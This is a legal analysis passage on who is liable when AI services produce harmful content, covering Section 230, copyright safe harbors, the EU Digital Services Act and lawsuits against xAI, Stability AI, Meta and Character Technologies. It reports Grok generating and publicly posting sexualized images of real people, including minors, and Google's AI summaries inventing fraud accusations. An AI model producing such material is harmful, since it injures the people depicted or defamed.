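The third question will decide most disputes about AI. A company can be an "information content provider" if it is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. Many courts ask whether it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a case against Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit protected the site for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools the site had designed to filter people by sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children.

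The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the arguments on both sides. In favor of protection, the legal scholar Jess Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that it builds its answers from material other people wrote. Courts have already protected search engines that edit snippets of other websites, and two trial courts protected automatically suggested search terms that were allegedly defamatory. A language model also uses the same process, predicting likely words, to produce lawful text for one user and unlawful text for another, so one could argue that the tool is neutral and the user is responsible for the difference.

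The main argument against protection is that a model composes its answer. It can invent an accusation that appears in neither the prompt nor the training data, so no other person provided it. Some respond that a model only rearranges words from its training data. An article in the Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also write by rearranging words they have encountered, but are still liable for libel. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" content, the functions listed in Section 230. The two legislators who wrote the law have also said that it does not cover AI chatbots.

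The case against protection seems stronger when a model supplies the unlawful part. Henderson and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum from a search engine, which Section 230 probably covers, to a "creative engine", which it probably doesn't. A system that only quotes existing pages is close to a search engine. A nudify site is close to a creative engine because, although the customer supplies the photograph, the model supplies the nude body that makes the picture unlawful. The developer of a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a threatening letter would have a better defense, because the user supplied the threat.

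On March 24, 2026, Judge Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco issued two rulings that show how much can depend on this distinction. Both cases concerned Facebook advertisements for a scheme to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. Goldman (2026) compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool to write text and make images for their advertisements. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He said that the scammers had inspired the wording, but that it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge dismissed that case because the scammers alone had created the unlawful content.

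Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the advertisements, so nobody at the company knew they were fraudulent. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman criticizes the judge for rushing the question of when a company knows what its software has processed. That question matters to any provider that uses automated abuse checks.

The judge dismissed *Bouck* anyway in June, because a federal securities statute bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The plaintiffs had answered Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements, but that argument made the suit about Meta's own false statements and so brought it under the statute. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. The statute would not bar a suit by a victim of an AI-written romance fraud.

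*Bouck* is an early ruling by one trial judge, who took the allegations as true, and appeals courts have yet to settle the issue. Companies have also differed on whether to raise Section 230. Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised it against the claims over its chatbot. OpenAI did raise it in *Raine* the following month, NBC News reported. The issue may come up again in a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned their photographs into sexual images (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

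Miers has since suggested a narrower case for protecting developers, telling Reason in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that liability is hard to justify when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. This may be good policy, but it is closer to a negligence rule than to Section 230, which does not require providers to have safeguards.

The debate concerns the company whose model produced the material. If a user makes a deepfake elsewhere and posts it on X, X is an ordinary host of someone else's content. A federal judge relied on this when he ruled against a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

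### Resellers, hubs and hosts under Section 230

An API reseller passes along answers that another company's model generated, so it can argue that someone else provided the content, even if the developer cannot. This argument might fail under *FTC v. Accusearch*. In that case, a website sold confidential phone records that it had requested and paid for from outside researchers, and the court held the website responsible for developing the content.

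A reseller also pays for what it passes on. But an ordinary reseller doesn't ask the model for anything unlawful, because the request comes from a user. A reseller would be much more like Accusearch if it added hidden instructions that steered the model toward sexual deepfakes. No court appears to have ruled on whether an API reseller is protected, so its protection is a prediction. If courts do protect resellers and not developers, the victim in example B would have to sue the developer, which is the company that knows least about the user.

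A model hub resembles an app store, since both distribute software that other people upload. In late September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Google over "pig butchering" apps on Google Play, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Pig butchering scammers win a person's trust and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment, in this case in cryptocurrency. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised its store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims even though they concerned Google's own advertising, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

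The ruling helps hubs, but the comparison is imperfect because a scam app deceives people directly, whereas a model does no harm until someone runs it. A victim could therefore argue that she is suing the hub for supplying a dangerous tool, not for acting as a publisher. The hub would reply that her real complaint is that it failed to remove a user's upload. Most courts would probably agree with the hub, because *Zeran* protects decisions about whether to remove users' content.

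Hubs can lose this protection if they do more than store files. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes EZ Lynk as running a type of app store for software that customizes vehicles. The federal government sued EZ Lynk because some of this software disabled emissions controls. In August 2025, the Second Circuit allowed the suit to proceed because the government had alleged that EZ Lynk helped develop the software. A hub that worked with its users on models of real people would take a similar risk.

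A hub that lets visitors try a model on its site, as Hugging Face briefly did with GPT-4chan, is also running the model and may count as a creator of the output. Recommendations may also be unprotected in some states. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts earlier rulings that protected recommendation algorithms with *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's personalized recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

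Cloud hosts have the most favorable precedents, one of which is uncomfortably close to example A. Hollie Toups and 16 other women sued over Texxxan.com, a site that published intimate photographs of women without their consent. They also sued its web host, GoDaddy, for negligence, invasion of privacy and emotional distress, as Courthouse News reported. The trial judge ruled against GoDaddy, but a Texas appeals court reversed the decision in 2014. Goldman (2014) argued in *Revenge Porn Is Bad, But It's Not GoDaddy's Fault* that the trial judge's error was obvious because Section 230 protects web hosts from liability for the sites they host.

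The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2023) reached a similar result in *Rigsby v. GoDaddy*, a case about a gambling site that appeared at a charity's former web address. Weintraub's *GoDaddy Obtains Section 230 Immunity Despite Plaintiffs’ “Sympathetic” Claims* reports that the court held that supplying a domain name and hosting did not amount to a material contribution to the site.

These rulings are a serious problem for a victim who says that a cloud host aided a nudify site by continuing to serve it after receiving a detailed complaint. Under *Zeran*, the host keeps its protection regardless of what it learned from the complaint.

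She has one argument that the women in the Texxxan case lacked, which is that the host in example A supplies the processors that make the fake photographs. GoDaddy only stored and delivered photographs that already existed. She could say that she is suing over the making of the image, not its publication, especially if the site sent it only to the customer who ordered it. The judge in *Doe v. Cloudflare* read Section 230 to cover the spreading of content generally, but Cloudflare had not supplied the means of creating any. The host would answer that the operator provided the content, because the operator chose the model and wrote the software. That is a good answer to the third question but leaves the second open.

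A host risks little of its Section 230 protection by looking for abuse. The law separately protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, and in *Ryan v. X* (2024) a federal judge held that X kept its protection when it moderated with AI. Moderating therefore largely no longer creates the liability it did for Prodigy, but a host that does nothing also keeps its protection.

### Copyright and the DMCA

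Providers rely on Section 512 for protection from copyright claims. Congress enacted it in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA. It protects four functions separately, so one of a company's services can qualify while another does not.

| Function | Main conditions | Nearest provider of AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit: carrying material between points the user chooses | The provider does not choose or change the material, and keeps no lasting copy. | An internet provider. A reseller might try this argument, but a model's answer is new material and not something the user chose to send. |
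| Caching: keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery | The provider follows the original site's rules for updating copies. After notice, it removes copies of material that the original site has taken down or that a court has ordered removed. | A content delivery network. |
| Hosting: storing material at a user's direction | The provider does not know of the infringement, or removes the material promptly once it does. It must not profit directly from infringement that it can control. | A cloud host or a model hub. |
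| Linking: directing users to material elsewhere | Much the same as for hosting. | A search engine or a directory of models. |

The safe harbor for hosting is the most important one for AI infrastructure. To qualify, the host must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the material to remove, and states under penalty of perjury that the sender has authority to act for the owner. The host then removes the material promptly and informs the customer who posted it. If the customer objects in a counter-notice, the host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner has sued.

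No provider has to search for infringement, but all four kinds must have and apply a policy of ending service for repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the Fourth Circuit denied Cox the safe harbor because the company had not applied its policy in any consistent way.

Section 512 can also help identify an anonymous operator. Without first filing a lawsuit, a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires a host to reveal what it knows about an alleged infringer. Courts have refused these subpoenas against companies that only carry traffic, and the host's answer may be useless if its records contain a false name.

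The procedure works well for a photograph on a website, but what a copyright owner can demand is less clear when the file is an AI model. The owner's notice must identify material that infringes or is "the subject of infringing activity", and a model file consists of numbers that encode what the model learned. If some of those numbers let the model reproduce a book almost word for word, the file arguably contains a copy.

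Courts have disagreed about whether a model can itself be a copy of the works used to train it. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), a federal judge in California rejected the theory that Meta's language model was an infringing version of the books used to train it. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another judge on the same court let artists pursue a claim that an image model contained copies of their work. Two European trial courts also differed in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics and that this was copying. The rulings differ partly because some models memorize more than others.

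A hub that receives a notice about a model can keep the safe harbor available by removing the model, whether or not it infringes. This gives copyright owners some power over hubs even where their legal claim is weak. A woman whose face someone used to train a deepfake model is in a worse position, because nobody owns copyright in a face. She could send a valid notice only if she owned the copyright in the training photographs, and she would still have to argue that the model copied them.

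*Cox* has made the safe harbor less valuable, as Justice Sotomayor warned, but Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* advises most providers to keep complying. The safe harbor also covers direct infringement, which *Cox* did not address and which remains a risk for companies that copy or distribute users' files. Compliance makes early dismissal more likely and is fairly inexpensive.

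The safe harbor protects hosts less reliably against vicarious liability, which *Cox* left unchanged. Its condition about profit and control closely resembles the test for vicarious liability, so metered fees could count against a host under both. However, courts have required more than the ordinary ability to remove material before disqualifying a host for having control under Section 512, so a host may still qualify.

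### Hosting under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, applies to nearly all illegal content, including copyright infringement, defamation and fake nudes. It carried over three exemptions from a 2000 EU directive. They cover "mere conduits", which transmit information without choosing or changing it, caching services, which keep temporary copies, and hosting services, which store information that customers provide. The exemptions only limit liability, so even when none applies, a victim must still prove a claim under the law of a member state.

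Unlike Section 230, the hosting exemption depends on knowledge. A host loses it if it actually knows of illegal content and does not act quickly to remove it. In a claim for damages, it is enough that the host was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A notice creates actual knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about the nudify site in example A could easily meet this standard, since the site openly advertises what it sells. The cloud host would then have to act or risk liability in Europe, but in the United States it could probably ignore the same complaint unless it concerned copyright or a federal crime.

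The DSA bars governments from requiring general monitoring, so the host doesn't have to check every customer's site for illegal material. It doesn't lose the exemption just for checking voluntarily, but it must act on anything illegal it finds. The exemption doesn't excuse a company from its own duties under EU data protection law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* (2025).

Renting out processors probably counts as hosting, at least in part. The DSA's introductory text names cloud computing as an example of hosting, and the host in example A stores the operator's website, model and finished images, all of which the operator provides. But the legal definition refers only to storage, so a victim could argue that the exemption covers the stored images and not the computing that produced them. A court might well find that distinction artificial, given that lawmakers had cloud computing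 in mind. Model hubs fit the definition more easily, because users upload the files and the hub stores them.

Selling access to a model through an API is much harder to describe as hosting. The developer may store a customer's prompts, but its own model generates the answers. A Munich court considered a similar question on May 28, 2026, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. PPC Land reports that the summaries falsely linked two publishing companies to fraud. The publishers complained to Google, but a search eight days after their first letter still produced much the same claims. Google argued that it was only hosting other people's information.

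The court rejected this defense because Google's own system had generated the text. Some of the claims did not appear in any of the pages the summaries cited, so the publishers could not have sued those websites instead. The court reasoned that if Google were merely an intermediary, the publishers might have nobody to hold responsible. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management.

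The same reasoning would probably deny the exemption to a developer that sells access to its model, since the developer's system wrote the text the customer receives. How it applies to the reseller in example B, which neither wrote the text nor stored it for a customer, is less clear. The reseller could claim to be a mere conduit, but that exemption requires it not to select or change the information it transmits. A reseller that rewrites prompts or chooses which model answers them would have difficulty qualifying.

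## What have lawsuits over AI services tested so far?

Few victims have made these arguments against companies that supply AI infrastructure. Most suits so far are against model developers, and most are at an early stage, so many of the facts are still allegations. The main exceptions are copyright cases in China and England, which courts have decided after a full hearing.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the most frequent defendant in the abuse cases. Elon Musk merged the company into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*, but many court papers still use the name xAI.

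### When one company runs both the model and the app

Harm is easiest for a victim to trace when the AI's developer also runs the service, as with Grok. Grok has its own app and website and is built into the social network X, where users could tag it in a reply and ask it to alter someone else's photograph. Grok then posted the result publicly.

An anonymous woman filed the first of the proposed class actions in January 2026 (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). The day after she posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result on X. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she also accuses xAI of skipping the standard precaution of removing sexual and abusive material from training data.

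The case now has four plaintiffs. Three are X users, including a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says a relative used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor.

xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings or move it to Texas. It argued that the three X users had accepted terms requiring suits in northern Texas when they clicked "Got it" on an update notice and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screen each of them saw. In September 2026 the judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

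That ruling does not address whether xAI is liable. Still, the dispute points to a weakness in relying on terms of service, because many victims of image abuse never signed up for the service that harmed them. A cloud host or reseller would have the same difficulty, since its contract is with the operator.

If the case reaches a decision on liability, the court may have to decide whose act it is when a user types a prompt and Grok makes and posts the picture. The *Bouck* ruling on Meta's advertising tool favors the plaintiffs, because there too the company's own software had created the material. In a later proposed class action, the plaintiff alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive images back into Grok's training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove this, xAI will find it harder to argue that only its users wanted the images.

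Oregon and Virginia announced suits under consumer protection law on November 23, 2026. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon accuses xAI and related companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and hiding known risks. The state cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images for X in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated those numbers from a random sample of 20,000 images. Not all sexualized images are illegal, so the estimate is better evidence of how widely people used Grok to make such images than of how many crimes they committed.

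The company replied that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, which it tightened after the misuse came to light. That defense may be weaker against Oregon than against a victim, because Oregon's case is about what the company told consumers. The state doesn't need to find a particular user or prove who was responsible for a particular image. A cloud host that advertised strict abuse controls and did not apply them could face a similar suit. A host that promised nothing would be safer, which gives hosts a reason to promise less.

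### Jane Doe 4 and the missing address

Jane Doe 4, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, accuses xAI of making a user harder to find. In July 2026 she joined another proposed class action, which three Tennessee teenagers had brought in March. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), she alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph, taken when she was about 11. She also alleges that xAI sent only one report about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports from American internet companies.

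That report allegedly contained the original, innocent photograph but none of the generated images. It also lacked the stepfather's internet address, which xAI allegedly did not provide despite several requests from investigators. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing her, says this delayed the investigation for weeks. Police eventually identified and charged the stepfather, who died soon afterwards.

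xAI has not answered these allegations publicly in any detail. In a different case it stated that it had made 73,604 reports to the center in 2026 and that they had led to at least 244 arrests, figures quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Oregon alleges that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onward were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since a company can report often and still leave out what the police need most.

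Jane Doe 4's case is difficult because the law requires companies to report suspected abuse but gives them some freedom over what they include. NCMEC wrote in March that many providers leave out useful details because the law does not require those details. She may therefore need to rely on ordinary negligence. The Tennessee plaintiffs had already pleaded "negligent undertaking", a rule that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care. She would also have to show that the delay harmed her, for example because her stepfather made or traded more images during those weeks.

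If a court accepted such a claim, the ruling could affect services well beyond Grok. The provider would be liable for its own failure to help identify a user, so the plaintiff would not need to show that the provider had intended or assisted the abuse.

### When a developer sells access to another company's app

The three Tennessee teenagers originally made a different allegation, the closest any case has come to example B. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) begins in December 2025, when an anonymous Instagram account warned Jane Doe 1 that someone she knew had posted sexual images of her on a server on the chat platform Discord. He had allegedly made them from ordinary pictures, including one from homecoming and one from her yearbook. The server also held images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month, and an investigator said he had traded the files in Telegram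 groups with hundreds of members.

The direct wrongdoer was therefore known and in custody, but the plaintiffs did not know for certain which company's model he had used. According to the complaint, the police told one girl's mother that he had used an app on his phone that ran on xAI's technology. The plaintiffs alleged "on information and belief" that the app's owner had bought access from xAI. Lawyers use this phrase for something they have reason to believe but cannot yet prove.

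The plaintiffs' argument depended on Grok being a closed model that runs on servers xAI controls. The app only sends the photograph and prompt to those servers and receives a picture back. The plaintiffs therefore argued that xAI itself produced the illegal images, possessed them at least briefly, and distributed them, regardless of whose brand was on the app. They called the app a "cut-out" that let xAI profit while trying to avoid liability.

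This makes a seemingly remote supplier a direct wrongdoer, which would avoid most of the obstacles in *Cox* and *Taamneh*. It would also help plaintiffs with Section 230, because the model generated the unlawful part of each picture. The reseller in example B would have a better defense than the developer because it runs no model. But it passes on the finished picture, so a court might still ask whether it knowingly distributed the image.

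The plaintiffs' main problem is proving that xAI acted knowingly. Their first three claims rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual abuse images recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. The underlying crimes require a defendant to act knowingly. xAI can say that no employee saw these images and that it did not know they existed. The plaintiffs answer that xAI knew in general what Grok would produce, because it marketed a "spicy" mode and because a model that can sexualize adults can do the same to children. Such general knowledge was not enough to make the social networks liable in *Taamneh*, but the networks had not made the terrorists' videos.

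The plaintiffs also used the trafficking statute under which G.G. sued Salesforce, presumably because its "should have known" standard is easier to meet. They argue that producing and trading the images amounts to a commercial sex act. This seems a stretch, because although the man allegedly enticed one of the girls to send him photographs of herself, the sexual content came from the software. The remaining claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and the right of publicity.

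The complaint also has a weakness in its evidence that xAI sold access to outside apps. It cites an announcement of January 28, 2026, in which xAI launched an interface for its image and video tools and named several business customers, but police had arrested the man a month earlier. The announcement makes it plausible that xAI sold such access in general, but it doesn't show that this app had it in 2025.

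In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court held a website's owner liable for copyright infringement, even though the site's image generator came from another company through an API. The site let paying members generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It treated whoever offered the service to the public as its provider, so an app's owner could not avoid liability by pointing to its supplier. The case did not address the supplier's own liability.

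### When the developer has given the model away

In March 2026 the Tennessee plaintiffs alleged that the app "relied on Grok's image- and video-producing tools". In July they amended their complaint to allege that it instead used the image tools of Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight model Stable Diffusion, and added Stability as a defendant.

It isn't clear whether the three teenagers still claim that the app used Grok as well. Some apps use more than one model, so both allegations could be true. The lawyers now propose two nationwide classes, one for people whose childhood pictures were altered through Grok and one for those harmed through apps built on Stability's models. Jane Doe 4 and another new plaintiff, Jane Doe 5, allege that their abusers used Grok itself, so the case against xAI no longer depends on identifying which model the Tennessee man's app used.

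The change shows how hard it can be to trace a model, even though the police had the man and his phone and the plaintiffs had experienced lawyers. A picture usually carries no reliable mark of the model that made it, and an app's owner need not tell customers which model the app uses. A victim of the nudify site in example A would normally start with much less. She may have to sue a host or the app's owner first to obtain the records that show whose model was used.

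The type of model also affects what those records can prove. If the app had sent requests to xAI, both companies might have logs of them, and a court could order each to search its logs. If the app's owner had instead downloaded Stable Diffusion and run it independently, Stability would have no such logs. The app and whoever rented it computers would have the records.

The plaintiffs cannot make exactly the same legal argument against xAI and Stability. xAI allegedly produced the pictures on its own servers, but the developer of a downloaded model does not run it for the app. The case against Stability therefore concerns what the company put into the model and how it released it.

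CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* describes a lawsuit alleging that Stability released the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse images. Stability strengthened the safeguards in version 2.0, then allegedly weakened them again because users complained. Developers of nudify apps allegedly built on the resulting models.

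The best-known evidence is not enough to support the allegation about the first version. A Stanford study found the abuse images in the dataset in 2023, but Stability had already moved on to version 2 by November 2022, so the study doesn't show what Stability knew when it released the first version.

The allegation about later versions looks stronger. Stability said publicly in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material out of version 2's training data. If so, it knew how to reduce the risk, which matters because a plaintiff claiming defective design usually has to point to a safer alternative. Michigan Public also cites a study in which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher share of sexual content. Those findings are consistent with the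 plaintiffs' account but do not prove Stability's motive. The company calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards.

Stability could also argue that the app's owner changed the model. A manufacturer is often not liable for a product that someone else has substantially altered, and the plaintiffs alleged in their March complaint that Grok had reached the public unaltered. People who build nudify tools commonly retrain open models on sexual images or remove the models' filters. The plaintiffs would have to show that such changes were foreseeable, or that the model could cause the harm without them.

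If a court lets this claim proceed, it will accept that the developer of an open-weight model may owe a duty to people harmed through apps the developer has never heard of. The ruling would also matter to model hubs, because American products liability often extends to sellers and distributors as well as manufacturers. A plaintiff who established that a model was defective might next sue the hub that distributed it. The hub could still invoke Section 230 and argue that it sells nothing when downloads are free.

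### Whether the model itself infringes copyright

Stability has already won most of an English case about its model Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over the pictures the model generated, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

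Getty's remaining copyright claim was for "secondary infringement". In English law this means dealing in infringing copies made by someone else, for example by importing or distributing them, while knowing or having reason to believe that they infringe. Getty argued that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, were such a copy. If so, anyone who knowingly distributed the weights in the United Kingdom, including a model hub, would have risked liability.

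In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of Getty's argument, holding that an infringing copy need not be a physical object and can be a file on a remote server. But she also held that it must at some point contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never did, even though the training had involved copying. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this question. If her decision is reversed, it might become unlawful for hubs to distribute a model in Britain even if it was trained lawfully abroad.

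Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because early versions of the model had sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark. The judge rejected Stability's argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible, because Stability, rather than its users, controlled the training data. That reasoning is closer to the Tennessee plaintiffs' case against xAI than to their case against Stability, since the ruling concerned pictures that people generated through Stability's own services.

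### When a platform hosts models that users made

The closest ruling on a model hub also concerns Ultraman. A platform in Hangzhou let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on model that steers a larger image model toward a particular character or style. Users could publish their LoRAs for others to generate pictures with. Some published Ultraman LoRAs, and the company that held the Chinese rights to the character sued the platform.

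The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in 2024 that an AI platform had not directly infringed copyright in the character Ultraman, because users had chosen the pictures, trained the models and published them. But it held the platform liable for helping those users. The court noted that Ultraman is famous in China, that the models and pictures were easy to see on the site, and that the platform earned money from the service. It concluded that the platform should have known about the infringement and had failed to take reasonable precautions. It ordered the platform to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. A higher Hangzhou court upheld the judgment at the end of December 2024.

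The Hangzhou case is a true case of secondary liability, and the outcome depended on what the platform *should have known*. An American court could not use that standard for contributory copyright infringement after *Cox*, which requires proof of intent. A European court might reach the same result more easily, since the EU's hosting exemption depends on what the host knew.

The case is more relevant to hubs that train and run models than to sites that only offer files for download. The Hangzhou platform trained the add-ons and generated the pictures on its own system, so it could have blocked the word "Ultraman" or stopped the models from running. A download site has fewer ways to intervene. Civitai is more like the Hangzhou platform because it has also offered training and image generation on its site.

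The judgment would also be harder to apply to a private person's face. A moderator could recognize Ultraman but couldn't tell whether an unknown woman had agreed to a model of her. A court would probably want a complaint from her before holding the platform liable, unless the model's page made its purpose obvious. No American court appears to have decided a comparable claim against Hugging Face or Civitai.

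### When the supplier provides computing power

The nearest American test of a cloud host's liability came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot character on its app. She also sued Google, which did not run the app. Two former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google later licensed the company's technology and hired them back.

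Garcia had two main theories of Google's liability as a supplier. She argued first that Google was a component manufacturer, because the app's language model had grown out of the founders' work at Google and Google had helped integrate it. Her second theory was aiding and abetting. She alleged that Google had supplied the cloud services and specialized processors the app depended on, even though its own researchers had warned of the dangers of chatbots that resemble people.

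In May 2025 Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando let both theories proceed. She rejected almost all of the defendants' arguments for dismissal, according to *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement welcoming the decision from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported Garcia. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Google had helped cause the boy's death. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning.

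The decision is useful to plaintiffs because it treated computing power as a possible form of substantial help. Before *Garcia*, a cloud host could have hoped to have such a claim dismissed early by arguing that it merely rented out machines. But Google was far from an ordinary host, because it allegedly knew the founders, the technology and the particular danger. The host in example A may know little more than a billing name until someone complains, and under *Taamneh* that difference in knowledge could decide the case.

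Garcia could also easily identify the company that ran the service. Her claim shows how a victim might sue a known operator's supplier, but not what a court would do if the operator were missing and the host were the only defendant. No American court appears to have held a cloud host liable because an unidentified customer used a model on its servers to hurt someone. A pending class action against Together Computer, which rents out computing for AI, is unlikely to settle that question, because the plaintiffs in *First Amended Complaint James v. Together Computer* (2026) are writers suing over copyright, not victims of a customer's abuse.

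### When the developer sues the user

xAI has tried to send some of the cost in the other direction. In July 2026 it sued one of its users in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested the man earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and xAI alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images from ordinary photographs. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, describes it as apparently the first time an AI developer has taken a user to court over images its own model made.

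xAI says the man opened several accounts and entered misleading prompts, Maruf reported for CNN. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes the company calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". xAI wants damages and a permanent court order against him. It also wants him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company, because its terms of service require users to repay its losses, or "indemnify" it.

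Techdirt finds this hard to accept from xAI, whose owner had joked about and promoted Grok's ability to put people in bikinis. A court could consider that history, since a company that encouraged a use may struggle to make its customers pay for all the consequences. The court might also refuse to let xAI pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the clause clearly allows that.

Despite the indemnity, victims can still sue xAI for the full amount, and xAI then has to recover what it can from the user. The same clause could appear in every contract in example B, so that the developer claims from the reseller, the reseller from the app company, and the app company from the user. In theory, the person who did the harm pays in the end, and the companies in between have a reason to choose their customers carefully.

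The loss is likely to fall on the last company that can be identified and made to pay. xAI could sue this man because the police had already arrested him, and he may never be able to pay a large judgment. Against a user who gave a false name and paid in cryptocurrency, the clause is useless, and the loss stays with the app, the reseller or the developer. A reseller that accepts anonymous customers would therefore take on a risk that its contract cannot pass on.

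## Which new laws put duties on the providers behind an AI service?

An indemnity only moves losses between companies that have agreed to it. A legislature can specify when a supplier must cut off a customer, as California did in Assembly Bill 621. That law took effect in January 2026 and could apply directly to the cloud host in example A.

### California's 30-day rule

Before AB 621, California law let people sue those who made or spread sexual deepfakes of them, but it did not cover the businesses that keep nudify sites running. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sponsored the bill because of this gap. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Deepfake pornography* (2025), he complained that such businesses, which he called "enablers of bad actors", could profit with impunity.

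As enacted, the California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) extends liability to anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the unlawful conduct. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A victim can therefore win with weaker evidence of the supplier's state of mind than *Taamneh* would require, and much weaker evidence than *Cox* requires in copyright cases.

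The law also defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexually explicit deepfakes. It treats the owner of such a service as having created and intentionally disclosed the images. It presumes the owner knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the owner produces that person's express written consent. A notice telling customers not to upload photographs without permission is no defense.

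A second presumption concerns suppliers. It applies to a company whose service "enables the ongoing operation" of a deepfake pornography service, if two things happen:

1. A person depicted in sexually explicit material, or a public prosecutor, gives the company evidence that it is supplying a service that breaks the law.
2. The company fails to take "all necessary steps" to stop supplying it within 30 days.

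A court can extend the deadline if police need more time for an investigation.

The evidence must include the name of the deepfake service, a general description of what the supplier provides to it, and the sender's contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a customer service email address or another reporting process on its website, the sender must use it. The sender doesn't have to name the operator, so people can still complain about a service whose operator is anonymous.

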